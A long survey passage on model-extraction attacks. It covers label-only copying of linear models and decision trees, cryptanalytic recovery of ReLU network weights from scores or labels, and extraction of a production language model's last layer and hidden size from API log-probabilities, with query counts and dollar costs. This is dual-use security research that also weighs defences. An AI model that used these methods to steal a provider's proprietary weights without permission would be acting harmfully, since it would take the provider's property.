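The RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many such features, so this approach fails and attackers have to retrain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries retraining needs by sending only one per round. In each round, their attacker generates random inputs, scores them with the current copy of the model, and sends the input whose raw score is closest to zero. On four data sets, this used about 5 to 220 times fewer queries than adaptive retraining.

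The new copies took fewer queries, but on three of the four data sets they were less accurate, by 2.9 to 4 percentage points. On the Mushroom data, for example, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 94.5% as the number of queries fell from 11,301 to 1,001. The largest reduction in queries was on the Adult data, where 48 queries gave 98.2% accuracy. That is very few for a data set with about a hundred features, so the result probably reflects something that made that model easy to copy and isn't a sound basis for generalising to other models.

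### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that an attacker who sees only labels is in the same position as a learner that can ask about any input, including one it has made up. Any algorithm for such a learner is therefore also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries, so advances in active learning can improve attacks even when the owner hides confidence values.

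To show that this matters, the paper applies an existing algorithm for linear classifiers that pass through the origin. The algorithm tracks all the weight vectors consistent with the answers so far and constructs queries that should each eliminate a large share of them. On the 64-feature digits data, it used 900 queries to bring the copied weight vector to within $10^{-4}$ of the original, after scaling both to length 1. At Amazon's price of \$0.0001 per prediction, the queries came to nine cents.

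The counting bound leaves little room to improve on this. Covering every direction in 64 dimensions to a distance of $10^{-4}$ takes about $2^{840}$ weight vectors, so no method can guarantee that precision with fewer than about 840 yes-or-no answers. The algorithm used about 7% more than that.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also compared the newer algorithm with Lowd and Meek's attack. On the breast cancer data, the newer algorithm reached the $10^{-4}$ target in 400 queries, while the older attack used more than 900 and ended at a distance of 0.162, an angle of about nine degrees. They acknowledge that the older attack wasn't designed to minimise this distance. The distance between weight vectors also doesn't measure how often two models assign different labels. Models whose boundaries are nine degrees apart may label almost every record identically if few records lie between the boundaries.

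*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the reported success of extraction comes from the data attackers are assumed to have, and that active learning gives less impressive results in comparable settings. One of its examples is Tramèr and colleagues' extraction of a network with around a thousand queries. This is presumably their 1,112-query attack, which used probabilities, so it isn't a fair comparison with learning from labels. The objection about data also has little force for linear models, which attackers can extract using made-up inputs. It is more persuasive for complex models, where responses to random inputs may reveal little about how the model treats real ones.

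### Decision trees

Path-finding fails on a classification tree that returns only labels. If the tree has two classes, each leaf returns one of two labels, so a line search misses every split between leaves with the same label.

Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only attacks on trees. They expected retraining to work poorly because tree-learning algorithms are greedy. These algorithms choose the split that looks best at the root, then at each node below, and never revisit earlier splits. A slightly different set of examples can lead to a different first split, which changes everything under it.

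Theorists had already shown that labels can be enough, at least when every feature is yes-or-no. The standard method, by Kushilevitz and Mansour, doesn't look for the tree's splits. It represents the tree as a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which checks whether an even or odd number of features in some set $S$ are "on". Writing the two labels as 1 and −1,

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}.$$

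The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all inputs, and measures how closely the label tracks that parity. Take a tree that returns −1 only when features 1 and 2 are both on. It equals

$$f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\chi_{\{1\}} + \tfrac12\chi_{\{2\}} - \tfrac12\chi_{\{1,2\}}.$$

If the model has 100 features, there are $2^{100}$ parity functions, but only these four have non-zero coefficients.

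Larger trees can be copied in a similar way. The absolute values of the coefficients of a tree with $m$ leaves add up to at most $m$, so only a limited number can be large. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* show that an attacker can keep only the large coefficients, of which there are at most $m^2/\varepsilon$, and have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. Taking the sign of the remaining sum gives a copy that disagrees with the tree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random inputs. The copy is a surrogate because it is a weighted sum, not a tree.

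The attacker can't check all $2^{100}$ coefficients, so the algorithm searches them in groups. It first separates the coefficients for sets that contain feature 1 from the rest, then divides each group by feature 2, and so on. At each stage it uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in a group, and drops the group if the sum is too small for any of its coefficients to be large. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so only a limited number of groups can remain. The estimates compare answers to inputs that match on some features and differ on others, so the attacker must be able to choose the inputs. A prediction API allows this, though Bshouty and Feldman (2002) note in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* that many learning applications don't.

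The number of queries needed to copy a decision tree depends on how exact the copy has to be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it as polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the copy may get wrong. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as polynomial in the number of features and $2^\delta$, where $\delta$ is the depth of the tree. The two descriptions are compatible because a leaf at depth $\delta$ can receive as few as one in $2^\delta$ of the possible inputs, so a copy that must get every leaf right needs an $\varepsilon$ smaller than $1/2^\delta$.

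This exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A tree can contain the earlier example, with a single "yes" leaf 17 levels down and "no" everywhere else. If the leaves had distinct confidence values, an attacker could use path-finding to approach the "yes" leaf one split at a time. With labels alone, every other leaf returns "no", so the attacker has to guess the whole combination.

Later work has reduced the number of queries, but it still grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. For a tree of depth $\delta$ with $n$ features, Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, report that Kushilevitz and Mansour's method needs about $2^{18\delta}\log n$ queries and a later randomised method by Feldman about $2^{2\delta}\log n$. They improve on both. The factor $2^{2\delta}$ is about 65,000 at depth 8 and about 17 billion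 at depth 17, the depth of the steak tree. These are worst-case guarantees for yes-or-no features, and a real tree, with most of its leaves near the top, might need far fewer queries.

Real trees also have numeric features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the method extends to features with several values. *Simple learning algorithms for decision trees and multivariate polynomials* also gives an algorithm for inputs that aren't uniformly distributed, though the copy it produces is again a formula, not a tree. Neither result gives a model's owner a practical estimate of how many queries an attack would need.

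Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a practical attack using importance-weighted active learning. For each random input, the attacker compares the current tree with an altered version that gives that input a different label. If both fit the earlier answers about equally well, the attacker sends the input to the service. Otherwise, the attacker sends it only with a smaller probability, and gives the answer extra weight in training to make up for the skipped inputs. The researchers had sorted numeric features into bins beforehand, so the attacker didn't have to search for exact thresholds.

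| Tree | Path-finding queries | Label-only queries | Original's accuracy | Label-only copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79% | 79.3% |

In the two largest attacks, using only labels took about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. But the accuracy figures only set limits on how often each copy agrees with its original. On the Adult data, agreement could be anywhere from 61.4% to 99%. On the steak data, the copy was so much more accurate than the original that the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test records, assuming both were tested on the same records. It is hard to see how a copy trained only on the original's answers could be that much more accurate.

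These results show that an attacker can use labels alone to build a tree that performs the task about as well as the original. They don't show that the attacker can recover the original tree's leaves, or even match its labels closely, so withholding confidence values may protect a classification tree considerably better than it protects a linear model.

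## Deep networks: raw scores compared with labels only

Retraining on labels gave only an approximate copy of a small neural network, even with 100 queries per parameter. To recover the exact parameters, an attacker has to exploit the way the network computes its answers. Researchers have known how to do this from raw scores for ReLU networks of any depth since 2020, and they extended the method to label-only services between 2024 and 2026. The label-only attack now works from start to finish on small trained networks, but it takes billions of queries and depends on conditions that many services don't meet.

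### How bends reveal the weights

A hidden unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$ outputs $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$. The unit is on when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and off when it is negative. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the network is linear. When the input moves far enough to switch a unit, the network follows a different linear formula and the slope of its output changes. At that point $w \cdot x + b = 0$, which gives the attacker an equation in that unit's parameters.

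Suppose a network has two features, one of its hidden units has weights 2 and −1, and the rest of the network multiplies this unit's output by 3. An attacker who sees raw scores can find a bend by moving along a straight line and watching for a change of slope. At the bend, $x$, the attacker takes a tiny step of size $\epsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, then the same step backwards, and computes

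$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta) + f(x-\epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon} = g\,|w \cdot \Delta|,$$

where $g$ is the multiplier, here 3. The linear parts of the network cancel out, and the unit is on for only one of the two steps. Changing only the first feature gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ and changing only the second gives $3 \times 1 = 3$, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Changing both at once gives 3. Weights of the same sign would have given 9, so these have opposite signs. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 : −1, and $b$ follows because the total is zero at $x$.

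The attacker still doesn't know the scale of the weights or their overall sign. The next layer can compensate for the scale, but the sign matters because it determines on which side of the bend the unit is active. Both signs produce the same bend, since $\max(0, t) = t + \max(0, -t)$ and the linear term $t$ cancels out of the formula. Researchers call the weights up to scale and sign the unit's signature, and they recover the sign in a separate step.

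Units in the second layer receive the first layer's outputs, so the attacker needs the first layer's weights and signs before attacking the second. With those, the attacker can compute the first layer's output for any query and treat it as the input to a network with one layer fewer. The attack proceeds one layer at a time, so a mistake in one layer affects every layer after it.

### Extraction from raw scores

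Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned this idea into an attack on networks of any depth in 2020. They treated extraction as a cryptanalysis problem because a ReLU network, like a block cipher, alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attack handles each layer. The attacker collects many bends, computes a candidate weight vector from each, and groups the candidates that agree. Units in the current layer produce large groups, while units in deeper layers produce small ones because their apparent weights change from region to region. If the attacker knows that the layer has 128 units, the 128 largest groups are those units' signatures.

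In most networks, the 2020 attack could find the signs only by trying the possible combinations, and a layer with 256 units has $2^{256}$ of them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found an efficient method in 2024. At a bend, they nudge the input in the direction that changes the target unit most. The change passes through that unit to the output only on the side where the unit is on, so the output tends to change faster there. Other units also respond to the nudge and can reverse the result at any one bend, but the difference shows up over many bends.

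The sign step made much larger networks feasible targets. The 2024 attack's largest network had eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters, according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024). The signature step came from the 2020 attack. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* combined the signature and sign steps into one attack, but on networks with at most 100 hidden units in two layers.

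Liu and colleagues carried out the complete attack on deeper trained networks in 2026. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes two difficulties they met. Sometimes a unit in the previous layer is off at every point where the target unit switches, so the bends contain no information about the weight connecting the two. Bends from a deeper layer can also agree with one another closely enough to be mistaken for those of a unit in the current layer. Liu and colleagues could reject these false units, but they recovered less of each deep layer because of the missing weights.

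According to Carlini and colleagues, these attacks rely on raw scores with 64-bit precision because they compute slopes from very small differences. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, knew of no earlier attack that recovered an equivalent network from probabilities. However, the full list of probabilities reveals the differences between raw scores. These differences are also linear within each region, so the list should support the same calculation if it has enough digits.

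### Finding the bends from labels

An attacker who sees only labels cannot detect most bends, because the label is the same on both sides. The label changes only where the two highest raw scores are equal, and one such point reveals nothing directly about a hidden unit. Carlini and colleagues instead examine the shape of the boundary between two labels. Within a region both scores are linear, so the boundary is flat. Where the boundary crosses into another region, the formula for one or both scores changes and the boundary usually turns. Some hidden unit's total is zero at that fold, which is called a dual point in some papers and an intersection point in others.

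To find a fold, the attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels and runs a line search between them to find a point on the boundary. A second search nearby gives another boundary point, and the line through the two points runs along the boundary. The attacker follows this line until it leaves the boundary, which means the boundary has turned.

The attacker then measures how the boundary tilts on each side of the fold. To do this, the attacker takes a small step along one feature and searches along a second feature for the distance back to the boundary. The ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the two features' coefficients in the boundary's equation. The attacker repeats this for each remaining feature. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so this takes 3,071 searches in all on each side of each fold.

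With three features, the boundary near a fold looks like a creased sheet of paper. The unit's total is zero on a plane that contains the crease, but infinitely many planes contain that line. A second crease made by the same unit elsewhere determines which plane it is. The unit's weight vector is perpendicular to that plane, so the plane gives the vector up to scale and sign. The same reasoning works with thousands of features, and two folds are normally enough for a unit in the first layer.

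The attacker doesn't know which folds come from the same unit, but can test them in pairs. Two lines chosen at random in space almost never lie in a common plane, so if two folds do, the same unit probably made both. The attacker uses these matches to group the folds by unit. Folds made by deeper units mostly match no others, so the attacker sets them aside for later.

In deeper layers, the attacker passes each fold through the layers already recovered and applies the same test to the result. A single fold reveals less here, because roughly half the units in the previous layer are off and give no information about their connections to the target unit. The attacker has to combine folds until every unit in the previous layer has been on at least once. Carlini and colleagues needed a few thousand folds for the early layers of their network but millions for some later weights, because a few units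 were hardly ever on.

To find the sign from labels, Carlini and colleagues measure distances instead of changes in the output. They start at a fold and walk along the boundary in both directions until they reach another fold caused by a later layer. On the side where the target unit is on, its changing output adds to the changes in later layers, so a later unit tends to switch sooner. A rough calculation suggests that later units should change about 1.4 times as fast on that side, and the measured ratio was about 1.2.

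Each fold gives one vote for a sign, and some votes are wrong. If the correct side wins with probability $0.5 + \delta$, the number of votes needed to keep the chance of error below $\alpha$ is at most

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}.$$

For a unit whose correct side wins 55% of the time, 99% confidence takes about 920 votes.

### Counting parameters and counting units

Chen and colleagues published the first label-only attack of this kind in 2024. They report extracting a network with $10^5$ parameters in several hours on a single processor core. Carlini and colleagues say the same attack worked only on tiny networks, with at most four hidden units.

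The two descriptions are compatible because a unit with many inputs has many weights. Four units with 25,000 inputs each have about 100,000 weights. Four units that take a CIFAR-10 photograph as input would have only about 12,300, so the network with $10^5$ parameters was presumably one of the networks that Chen and colleagues gave random weights instead of training on images.

The attack's cost depends mainly on the number of hidden units. For $n$ units in $k$ hidden layers, Chen and colleagues estimate the computation as roughly proportional to

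$$n \cdot 2^{n^2+n+k}.$$

This is about 17 million for four units in two layers, but about $5 \times 10^{34}$ for ten units. The number of queries also contains a factor of $2^n$, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as polynomial. The attack also works only on networks with a single output and two classes. An owner reading about an extracted network therefore needs to know how many hidden units and hidden layers it had, as well as how many parameters.

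Carlini and colleagues attacked their own network, which had 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters, 84% of them in the first layer. It classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 52% accuracy. They recovered the weights of each layer, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, and got every sign right, although 13 units needed a second run. However, they tested the steps of the attack separately and gave each step information that labels alone would not have supplied.

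| Step | Reported time on a 256-core machine | What the step received from inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding folds and computing signatures | About 16 hours | Exact slopes at the boundary, and exact parameters for all earlier layers |
| Grouping folds by unit | Left out | The researchers checked the grouping method afterwards |
| Recovering signs | About 8.5 hours | Folds for each unit, the boundary's tilt beside them, and exact parameters for all earlier layers |

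The experiment therefore supports the claim that each step works if the previous steps succeeded perfectly. It doesn't show that an attacker with only labels could have extracted this network, because small errors in the first layer might have ruined the later ones. Carlini and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept and leave a complete label-only version to future work.

They expected that grouping a million folds by comparing every pair would take weeks, but it may take far longer. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) timed a sample of comparisons and estimated that grouping only 100,000 folds for the first layer of this network would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, on their equipment.

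Their main contribution is a faster test of whether folds come from the same unit. The tilts on the two sides of a fold differ because one unit has switched, so that unit's weight vector is a combination of the two tilts. If two folds come from the same unit, both pairs of tilts can be combined to give this direction, so the four vectors span three dimensions instead of four. The test is faster because it checks only four vectors, while the earlier one compared about twice as many vectors as the layer had inputs. A second version estimates the unit's direction from each fold alone and groups the folds whose estimates are nearly parallel. It grouped 2,000 folds in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier test.

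With this method, Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the first layer of the 832-unit network in 6.4 hours, then 238 of the 256 signatures in the second layer in 4.2 hours. For this network, they used its internal slopes to find the folds. On a smaller network, with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units, they used labels alone to find folds, group them and compute signatures. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. After about 4.9 billion queries on the third layer, they had recovered 26 of its 64 signatures.

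### Units that never switch

Carlini and colleagues claim that the work their attack requires is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this. The claim assumes that an attacker can find folds for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. But a unit makes a fold only when it switches, and some units in trained networks rarely switch.

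A unit that is always off causes no difficulty because it never affects the output. A unit that is always on adds its total to the next layer at every input, so the attacker needs its weights, but it never makes a fold that would reveal them. Ito and colleagues found that, as trained networks got deeper, some units took exponentially many queries to switch. If a unit never switches, no number of queries can recover its weights separately. They also show that leaving such a unit out causes errors large enough to stop the attack from reaching the next layer.

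Carlini and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this problem. They wrote that the attack can't recover a unit that doesn't affect the decision boundary, but they considered such units unlikely in normally trained networks. According to Ito and colleagues, Canales-Martínez and colleagues looked for always-on units in their own network and found none. Liu and colleagues found some that were almost always on, but thought it unnecessary to identify them individually because recovering the last layer could absorb their effect.

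Such units are evidently more common in some networks than in others. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, Ito, Miura and Todo later excluded only two of the 512 units in layers two to five because they were always on or always off. In four narrower networks, they found none that were always on.

Ito and colleagues also propose a way around the problem. If a unit is always on, its ReLU has no effect, and its output is $w \cdot x + b$. A unit in the next layer multiplies this by a weight $v$, so the always-on unit contributes $v(w \cdot x + b)$ to that unit's total. The attacker can't separate $v$ from $w$, but needs only their product, which they can recover from the folds of the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the units treated as always on stay on.

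The objection to the polynomial claim seems correct for attacks that must recover every unit exactly, because a worst-case guarantee must also cover units that rarely switch. But this gives the model's owner little protection, because if a unit switches off once in a trillion inputs, a copy that treats it as always on will almost never be wrong as a result.

### A complete extraction from labels

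An updated version of Carlini and colleagues' paper includes a complete attack that uses only labels. The target network had 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, and the researchers built it for this test instead of training it. They made the weight vectors in each hidden layer perpendicular to one another and set the offsets so that each unit was on for about half of the sampled inputs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* argues that this design made the signs unusually easy to find. At some folds every earlier unit was on, and moving from there along the "off" side left the later layers unchanged.

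Ito, Miura and Todo attacked trained networks instead, using a new method for finding signs. A unit's weight vector contributes to the boundary's tilt only when the unit is on, so the tilt on the "on" side of a fold tends to align more closely with the weight vector or its opposite. The attacker compares the angles on the two sides at about 50 folds. The signature step has usually collected these folds already, so finding the signs usually takes no further queries. In trained networks, many units point in similar directions, which makes the comparison less reliable, and the method corrects for this using the other signatures in the layer.

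In a test on the digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, this method identified 506 of 510 signs correctly, and a further consistency check corrected the other four. Walking along the boundary identified 337 signs correctly with the same 50 folds per unit, though Carlini and colleagues had used up to 1,000. Both methods received exact information about the folds and earlier layers in this test.

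The complete attack had to use estimated weights and tilts, and it faced the same two problems as Liu and colleagues' attack. To find missing weights, it searched for folds where the relevant earlier unit was on. If there were none, it inferred the weights from the next layer. To reject false units, it predicted where a real unit would make new folds and checked whether the boundary turned there.

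The target networks had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Two classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and two classified pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Training data | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Agreement on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion ($2^{32.31}$) | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion ($2^{36.62}$) | 99.948% |
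| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion ($2^{32.30}$) | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion ($2^{36.62}$) | 99.744% |

On networks trained in an ordinary way, the attack used only labels to recover the parameters of every hidden unit that was on for more than 1% of the test inputs. After each weight vector was scaled to length 1, the largest error in any hidden unit was below $10^{-5}$.

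The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of random Gaussian noise. About half the values in such an input are negative, but pixel values in an ordinary image can't be. The missing units were nearly always off for noise. They might be on more often for real digits or clothes, which could make agreement lower on real images. Agreement could also be higher if real images lie further from the decision boundaries.

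The researchers used almost all their queries to find folds and measure the boundary's tilt beside them, at about 265,000 queries per fold. They collected 20,000 folds for the networks with four hidden layers and 400,000 for those with six. Adding two layers increased the number of parameters by 4% and the number of queries about twentyfold. This suggests that the number of queries depends much more on depth than on the number of parameters. However, the researchers chose the number of folds in advance, so these figures aren't the minimum an attacker would need.

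Copying the smaller networks took about 390,000 queries per parameter, and copying the larger ones took about 7.5 million per parameter. Copying a logistic regression from labels took only about 20 per parameter, but the copy was less exact. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would have cost about \$2.7 million for a network with four hidden layers and \$53 million for one with six. At 1,000 queries per second, the first would take two months and the second more than three years. Anyone with labelled digits could train a classifier this small for almost nothing, so the attack makes no sense as a way to avoid fees. An attacker who only needs matching labels could also train a surrogate with far fewer queries.

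### From signatures to a working copy

To copy a larger network, an attacker who has accurate signatures still needs the signs, offsets and output layer, and errors in any of these can make the copy's predictions wrong. In a working draft from October 2026, Biswas and colleagues built on Carlini and colleagues' code and tried to assemble complete networks. Their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs.

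These figures are low for an attack that had access to the original's slopes, hidden values and parameters during extraction. The copies did better than a baseline trained by distillation on all three performance measures that Biswas and colleagues report, so the recovered directions helped. On the two smallest artificial networks in the study, agreement ranged from 98.90% to 99.92% over 40 runs, measured on inputs not used to build or choose the copies.

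The deepest layers were the hardest to recover. On the largest artificial network, Biswas and colleagues recovered none of the units in the last hidden layer when the network used ReLU. They recovered between 51 and 57 when it used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, probably because a leaky unit always passes on some information about its input. Leaky ReLU didn't have this advantage for every network and layer.

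Biswas and colleagues used different targets and a different procedure, so their lower figures aren't directly comparable with the agreement of over 98% on the 16-unit-wide networks, and they don't show that label-only extraction must fail on larger networks. Still, the largest trained network that anyone in this line of work has extracted completely from labels has 96 hidden units, far fewer than the 832 in the network on which Carlini and colleagues tested the separate steps.

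### Conditions that a real service may break

The label-only attacks make four main assumptions. The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each. The service accepts any real numbers as input and calculates with high precision. The network uses ReLU units in fully connected layers, where every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer.

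Keeping the architecture secret, as many services do, may not protect them for long. When a service returns raw scores, Shen and colleagues recover the architecture together with the parameters. They guess the number of units in a layer, run part of the attack, and look for signs that the guess was wrong. If the layer has 16 units and they guess 20, the four extra units get weights of exactly zero when the attack recovers the next layer, so they can count these units and subtract them from the guess. They carried out the complete attack on a range of networks without knowing the depth or the widths. According to Shen and colleagues, an extended version of Carlini and colleagues' paper makes a similar argument for labels, where the number of groups of folds would reveal the number of units, but it does not include a complete experiment on a deep network.

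A network with other kinds of layers is safer for now, but researchers are extending the attacks to some of these. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, folds from different units can help recover the same weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues used this fact to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels in about 12.7 hours with 2.1 billion queries. The method depends on the network being linear within regions. Networks with attention layers, including most language models, are not linear within regions because they multiply computed values by one another.

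The published attacks assume 64-bit or similarly precise arithmetic, which is a less certain assumption because many networks run at 32 bits or fewer. Rounding inside the network slightly shifts the points where the label changes, and the attack must locate these points very accurately to measure the boundary's tilt. Carlini and colleagues note that each additional bit halves the rounding error with little extra computation, but an attacker can't choose the precision of someone else's service.

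Restricting inputs is probably the most effective protection for an image classifier. If each pixel has to be a whole number from 0 to 255, a search along one pixel ends after eight halvings and locates the boundary only to within 1/255 of the pixel's range. The attack relies on much finer steps and also sends values outside the valid range. Resizing or compressing images before classification would make the measurements even less precise. A service for tabular data has less of this protection if it accepts numeric fields with many decimal places and passes them to the network unchanged.

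## What language-model APIs leak through token probabilities

An attacker can recover the last layer of a language model without recovering any of the layers before it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the complete last layer of two OpenAI models for less than \$20. Their attack needed token probabilities and a setting that let customers favour particular tokens. It works with ordinary prompts, unlike exact attacks on ReLU networks, which need tiny changes to the input that are impossible with text.

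### Why the scores have low rank

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, all the layers except the last turn the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g$. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$, which gives a raw score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg.$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which the service uses to choose the next token. APIs that report these probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities.

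Here $h$ is the model's hidden size, or width, which is much smaller than its vocabulary. The first Llama models, which Meta released in 2023, had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000.

Take a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2, where the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Three prompts might give these scores:

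| Prompt | Hidden vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can work out that row C is row B minus row A. Any three hidden vectors of two numbers are linearly dependent, and multiplying them by $W$ preserves the dependence. The rank of the stacked answers (the number of linearly independent rows) therefore never exceeds 2, however many prompts the attacker sends. With a hidden size of 3, the first three rows would normally be independent and the fourth would not. The attacker can find the hidden size by collecting answers until new ones stop raising the rank.

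Log-probabilities work nearly as well as scores, because subtracting one token's value from all the others gives the same differences in both cases. These differences are still linear in the hidden vector, so their rank is also at most $h$.

Rounding errors make every row of a real stack look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore compute the singular values, which measure how far the rows spread in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts there was no drop, and with more it came almost exactly at 2,048. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but an estimate of 757. At the precision the model normally runs at, its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions,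 so the attack measured the width the model effectively uses.

### Extracting the layer from OpenAI's models

The same stack of answers also contains the matrix itself, in disguised form. In the example, an attacker could take rows A and B as the two columns of a new matrix $\tilde W$. Each column is $W$ times one of the hidden vectors, so

$$\tilde W = WG, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

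The attacker has $\tilde W$ but doesn't know $G$, which for a real model is an $h \times h$ matrix. A model with $\tilde W$ as its last layer would give exactly the same scores if its earlier layers produced $G^{-1}g$ instead of $g$.

Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can recover $W$ exactly from the scores of a standard transformer, the network behind nearly all language models. The other layers can compensate for any rotation of the hidden vector, just as a hidden unit's outgoing weights can compensate for a change in its incoming ones. In principle an attacker could narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, which would remove about half of its $h^2$ unknowns, but they have no efficient way to do this. For a model the size of Llama 7B, $G$ has about 17 million entries and $W$ has 131 million, so the attacker learns most of the layer but not the coordinates in which the model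 uses it.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models. The table gives the cost of the queries for each.

| Model | Hidden size | Finding the size | Extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

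OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. The paper states in one place that the full extraction worked on all five models, but the notes to its results clarify that the researchers didn't carry it out on the last three, to protect the weights.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" compared the matrices extracted from ada and babbage with the real ones, after choosing the linear transformation $G$ that made them match best. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the paper's tests on open models, random weights were off by about 0.02.

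The singular values can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm centres the hidden vector on zero before the last layer, which removes one dimension, while RMSNorm does not. A constant that the model adds afterwards normally hides the missing dimension, but subtracting the average output from every output cancels the constant, and the rank then falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this fall for both ada and babbage.

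### The same structure as a fingerprint

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. They define a model's image as the set of score lists it can produce. Two models of the same width almost never share an image, so the image identifies the model. For Pythia-70m, another open model, they could tell which saved version from its training had produced an output, because the output fitted that version's image and not the one before or after.

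This lets customers check on a provider. If the scores for a prompt change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the last layer has changed. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids it, but the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly. Finlayson and colleagues see these uses as a reason for providers to leave the interface open.

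They also tried to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. From nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities, they found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650, and guessed that the actual width was 4,096. They reasoned that widths are usually powers of two and that corrupted answers can only push the estimate up. The second point is sound, but the first is weak, because Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two Llama models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is a multiple of 512, would fit the measurement without any corrupted answers. Their estimate of about 7 billion active parameters is even less certain, because it depends on both the guess of 4,096 and typical proportions for models of that width.

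### One layer is not the whole model

None of these attacks copies a whole language model. The last layer holds about 2% of the parameters in Llama 7B and about 0.4% in Llama 65B. Someone who had only that layer could not generate text, because its input is a hidden vector that the earlier layers compute.

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are non-linear. They write that learning the last layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences, and ask whether such attacks add to the threat from imitating a model's text. Finlayson and colleagues also doubt that knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model.

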